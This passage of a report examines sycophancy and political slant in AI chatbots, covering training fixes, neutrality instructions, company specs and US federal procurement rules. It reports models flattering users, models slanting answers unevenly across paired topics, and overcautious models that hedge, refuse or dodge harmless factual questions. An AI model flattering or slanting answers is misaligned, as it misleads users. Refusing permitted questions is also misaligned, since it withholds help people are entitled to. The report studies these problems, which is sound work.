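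Results from commercial chatbots are rarer. Anthropic added artificial training examples about relationship advice when it developed Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on that subject and less often on other subjects too. Anthropic had found sycophantic behavior in 9% of real conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026).

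An AI classifier produced these numbers by assessing, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and kept its praise in proportion. The classifier has only the user's account of an absent partner, so it cannot always determine whether pushing back was right. Still, halving the rate in a leading model is encouraging and suggests that the habit isn't an unavoidable result of training on human ratings.

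### Training for equal treatment of left and right

Reducing slant requires a different kind of training. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, mostly by researchers at the Center for AI Safety, compares answers to matching requests about paired topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. One AI judge uses a list of 38 manipulation techniques to score whether the answers are equally fair in tone and framing. Another scores how helpful each answer is.

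The researchers used two scores because a model trained only for balanced framing learns to hedge and refuse on every topic, and one trained only for helpfulness learns to argue enthusiastically for whatever the user wants. For requests that train balance, they multiply the balance score by a helpfulness score, so a perfectly balanced refusal scores zero.

They trained Qwen3-14B, a small model from Alibaba, on about 500 requests of each kind.

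| Model | Even tone and framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

A small model outscored much larger ones after modest training, which suggests that covert slant persists partly because companies haven't trained against it in this way. The comparison favors the small model, since only it had practiced for this kind of test. However, the researchers used different AI models as judges for training and testing, and they also found improvements on tests with different prompts.

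More fundamentally, the method assumes that the two topics in a pair deserve the same treatment. If the evidence against one side's claim is stronger, an accurate model should criticize that claim more, and training it to criticize both sides equally would teach it false balance. The method therefore suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts.

### Neutrality instructions and their cost

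Changing a model's instructions is much easier than retraining it. In the study by Westwood and his colleagues, readers found answers less slanted when the model was told to be neutral. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a harder case, in which someone tells the model to write a politically biased summary of a text. A prompt that had the model reason step by step brought the summaries close to those it writes when nobody asks for bias. For more elaborate attempts to get biased summaries, the researchers had the model revise its own summary repeatedly to remove bias. But the summaries used for comparison can also be slanted.

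Neutrality instructions can also make a chatbot less useful. A chatbot told to avoid political opinions may dodge factual questions that only sound political, such as whether a city has a rent cap. Fisher and colleagues add that such instructions often fail on coded language and implicit bias, so a model may refuse harmless questions and still answer slanted ones.

The drawbacks of an instruction depend on its content. Naveed and Fain's instruction to put accuracy ahead of agreement made the assistant much more reliable under pressure without reducing its general knowledge, but people trusted it less. An instruction to separate facts from values would probably reduce usefulness less than one to avoid politics. Grok's instructions had unexpected effects, however, so a company should test any new wording on many topics before releasing it.

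### Broader searches and named owners

Telling an AI search tool to be neutral can't make up for one-sided sources. The tool could run a neutral query alongside the user's own to find a broader range of sources. Leung and Urminsky found that broader results changed people's beliefs without seeming less useful.

AI search tools could also disclose who is behind a source. In NewsGuard's audit, only one of 168 answers identified a cited site as partisan. The disclosure should be in the text of the answer, for example "according to a website run by a landlords' association", because a small label beside the link would be easy to miss and many people never open the links. It should describe the page as well as the owner, because a respected news site can also publish opinion pieces by members of the public.

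It can be hard to find out who owns a site. NPR's reporters couldn't identify the operators of 37 sites that looked like local newspapers, and a chatbot is unlikely to do better in a few seconds. But a warning that a site doesn't disclose its owner would still be useful.

### Memory, reminders and chosen perspectives

Users can reduce some bias by switching off a chatbot's memory, if the product lets them, which keeps old conversations out of political answers. The Center for Information Technology Policy found that memory had only a small effect on election answers, so switching it off can't do much about slant. It is probably more useful for personal advice, where the chatbot may have stored months of the user's complaints about a partner. A separate memory setting for political questions would let people keep memory on for everything else.

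The interface can also prompt people to consider the other side. Leung and Urminsky found that participants were less influenced by one-sided search results after imagining what the opposite search would show. A chatbot could offer a button labeled "What would critics say?" under an answer about rent caps, though the people who most need it may be the least likely to use it.

Fisher and colleagues point out that matching answers to the user's leaning gives people more control, and some would call this respect for their choices. A committed socialist who wants help with a speech, for example, doesn't need arguments for free markets each time. OpenAI similarly says it has its models follow users' instructions because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

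The argument for personalization is convincing when people have chosen it. Someone who types "explain this from a socialist perspective" knows what kind of answer to expect. But when a chatbot infers a user's politics from old conversations, she hasn't chosen a perspective and may think the answer is neutral. Personalization respects users more if they can see it and switch it off.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

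OpenAI now sets a similar boundary. It publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it reorganized on October 29, 2026, around five values: being faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions.

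Under OpenAI's updated Model Spec, a model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new passage covers how the model should use memories to judge what people want. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI discusses its commitment to designing ChatGPT to benefit users rather than to increase revenue or time spent on the site.

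These rules are clear about flattery but harder to apply when a user's wishes conflict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against models that optimize for "immediate approval" or privately decide what someone "really" wants. A model should instead raise points the user may have overlooked and let the user decide. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, considers many of the new examples too easy to show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases.

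Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models relies more on explaining the reasons for good behavior. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. Under the constitution, Claude should be even-handed on contested political questions, like a judge or civil servant, but should not pretend that there are two equal sides when the evidence is clear. Critics of false balance recommend a similar distinction between facts and values.

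Published tests show that AI models only partly follow their own companies' rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on some key points, including avoiding political manipulation. The scores don't show which model behaved better, because each company has its own rules. Both models are now old.

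GPT-5.5 did not look consistently objective in the Center for AI Safety's test. It listed ten kinds of harm when researchers asked it to criticize Christianity, but when they asked it to criticize Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" and offered a milder critique of particular laws and movements. Anthropic's own figure of 25% for relationship advice also shows a gap between what the company aims for and how its models behaved, at least before Opus 4.7.

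OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the new Model Spec. AI companies also have a commercial reason not to follow their own rules fully, since users tend to prefer answers that agree with them, although many do not. If a company measures success only by user ratings and time spent, its models will probably drift back toward agreeing with users, whatever its rules require.

### Government rules on neutrality

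The US federal government has used its purchasing power to demand neutral models. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It applies to large language models that federal agencies buy, not to chatbots for the public, and sets two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

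The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into instructions for agencies, which had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. At a minimum, agencies must ask a seller for its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for system prompts and the results of bias tests that use paired political questions. If a seller refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The instructions expire in December 2027 unless the office extends them.

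The Department of Energy (2026) says agencies must enforce both principles when they buy language models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, included them in a draft of a standard contract clause, but Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and other companies objected to the draft. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, lists the "unbiased AI principles" among the companies' complaints.

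The final clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, mostly drops that term and the ban on building partisan judgments into models. Companies must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). They must also report within seven days any change that materially increases bias. In the same month, the Pentagon told its purchasing staff that compliance with the White House's directives was mandatory and gave them sample contract language (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

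The main objection is that these rules let officials decide what counts as neutral. The order gives "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as its example of an "ideological dogma", a judgment many Democrats would call partisan. The Office of Management and Budget left the example out when it restated the principle. The GSA clause is milder in tone but gives officials wide discretion. They may test models for "unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government", and suspend a model at any time. A later administration could use the same words against answers that this one considers neutral.

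Defenders of the order can reply that a government, like any buyer, may choose what it buys and should not pay for a tool that contradicts its users. The order also leaves companies free to sell other models to the public, but separate versions are expensive to develop, so a change made for the government may well reach everyone. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* notes that OpenAI published its own test of political bias a few months after the order, when companies were under pressure to prove that their models were neutral. The timing doesn't show that the order caused the test.

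Rules for consumer chatbots would be harder to justify legally. Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment protects companies' speech as well as individuals', and that the Supreme Court has treated decisions about moderating content as a form of speech. Requirements to disclose test results and system prompts are easier to defend than a definition of neutrality, because they let outsiders judge the answers by their own standards. Under the federal rules, sellers already give some of this information to agencies, but not to the public.

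### Many chatbots with open leanings

Chatbots could have different, openly stated leanings, much as newspapers do, instead of all being neutral. Fisher and colleagues trace this idea to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who argued in 1919 that ideas should compete. No company or government would then have to define neutrality for everyone, and people could compare a conservative answer about rent caps with a progressive one.

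Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show people how a model leans on separate subjects, such as economic and social policy, and list likely sources of bias in its training. Countries would need different labels, since a position that is moderate in Sweden can be left-wing in the United States. It is unclear who should write the labels, and they could quickly go out of date, as Grok's changes in 2025 showed.

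Most chatbots also still lean the same way, so users have less choice than the number of products suggests. If people prefer chatbots that agree with them, many will pick one that shares their politics and never consult another, extending selective exposure from newspapers to chatbots. Users at least know what they have chosen if a chatbot's leaning is open. CNTI's interviewees often checked an answer by asking a second chatbot, which would catch more slant if they knew the two leaned in opposite directions.
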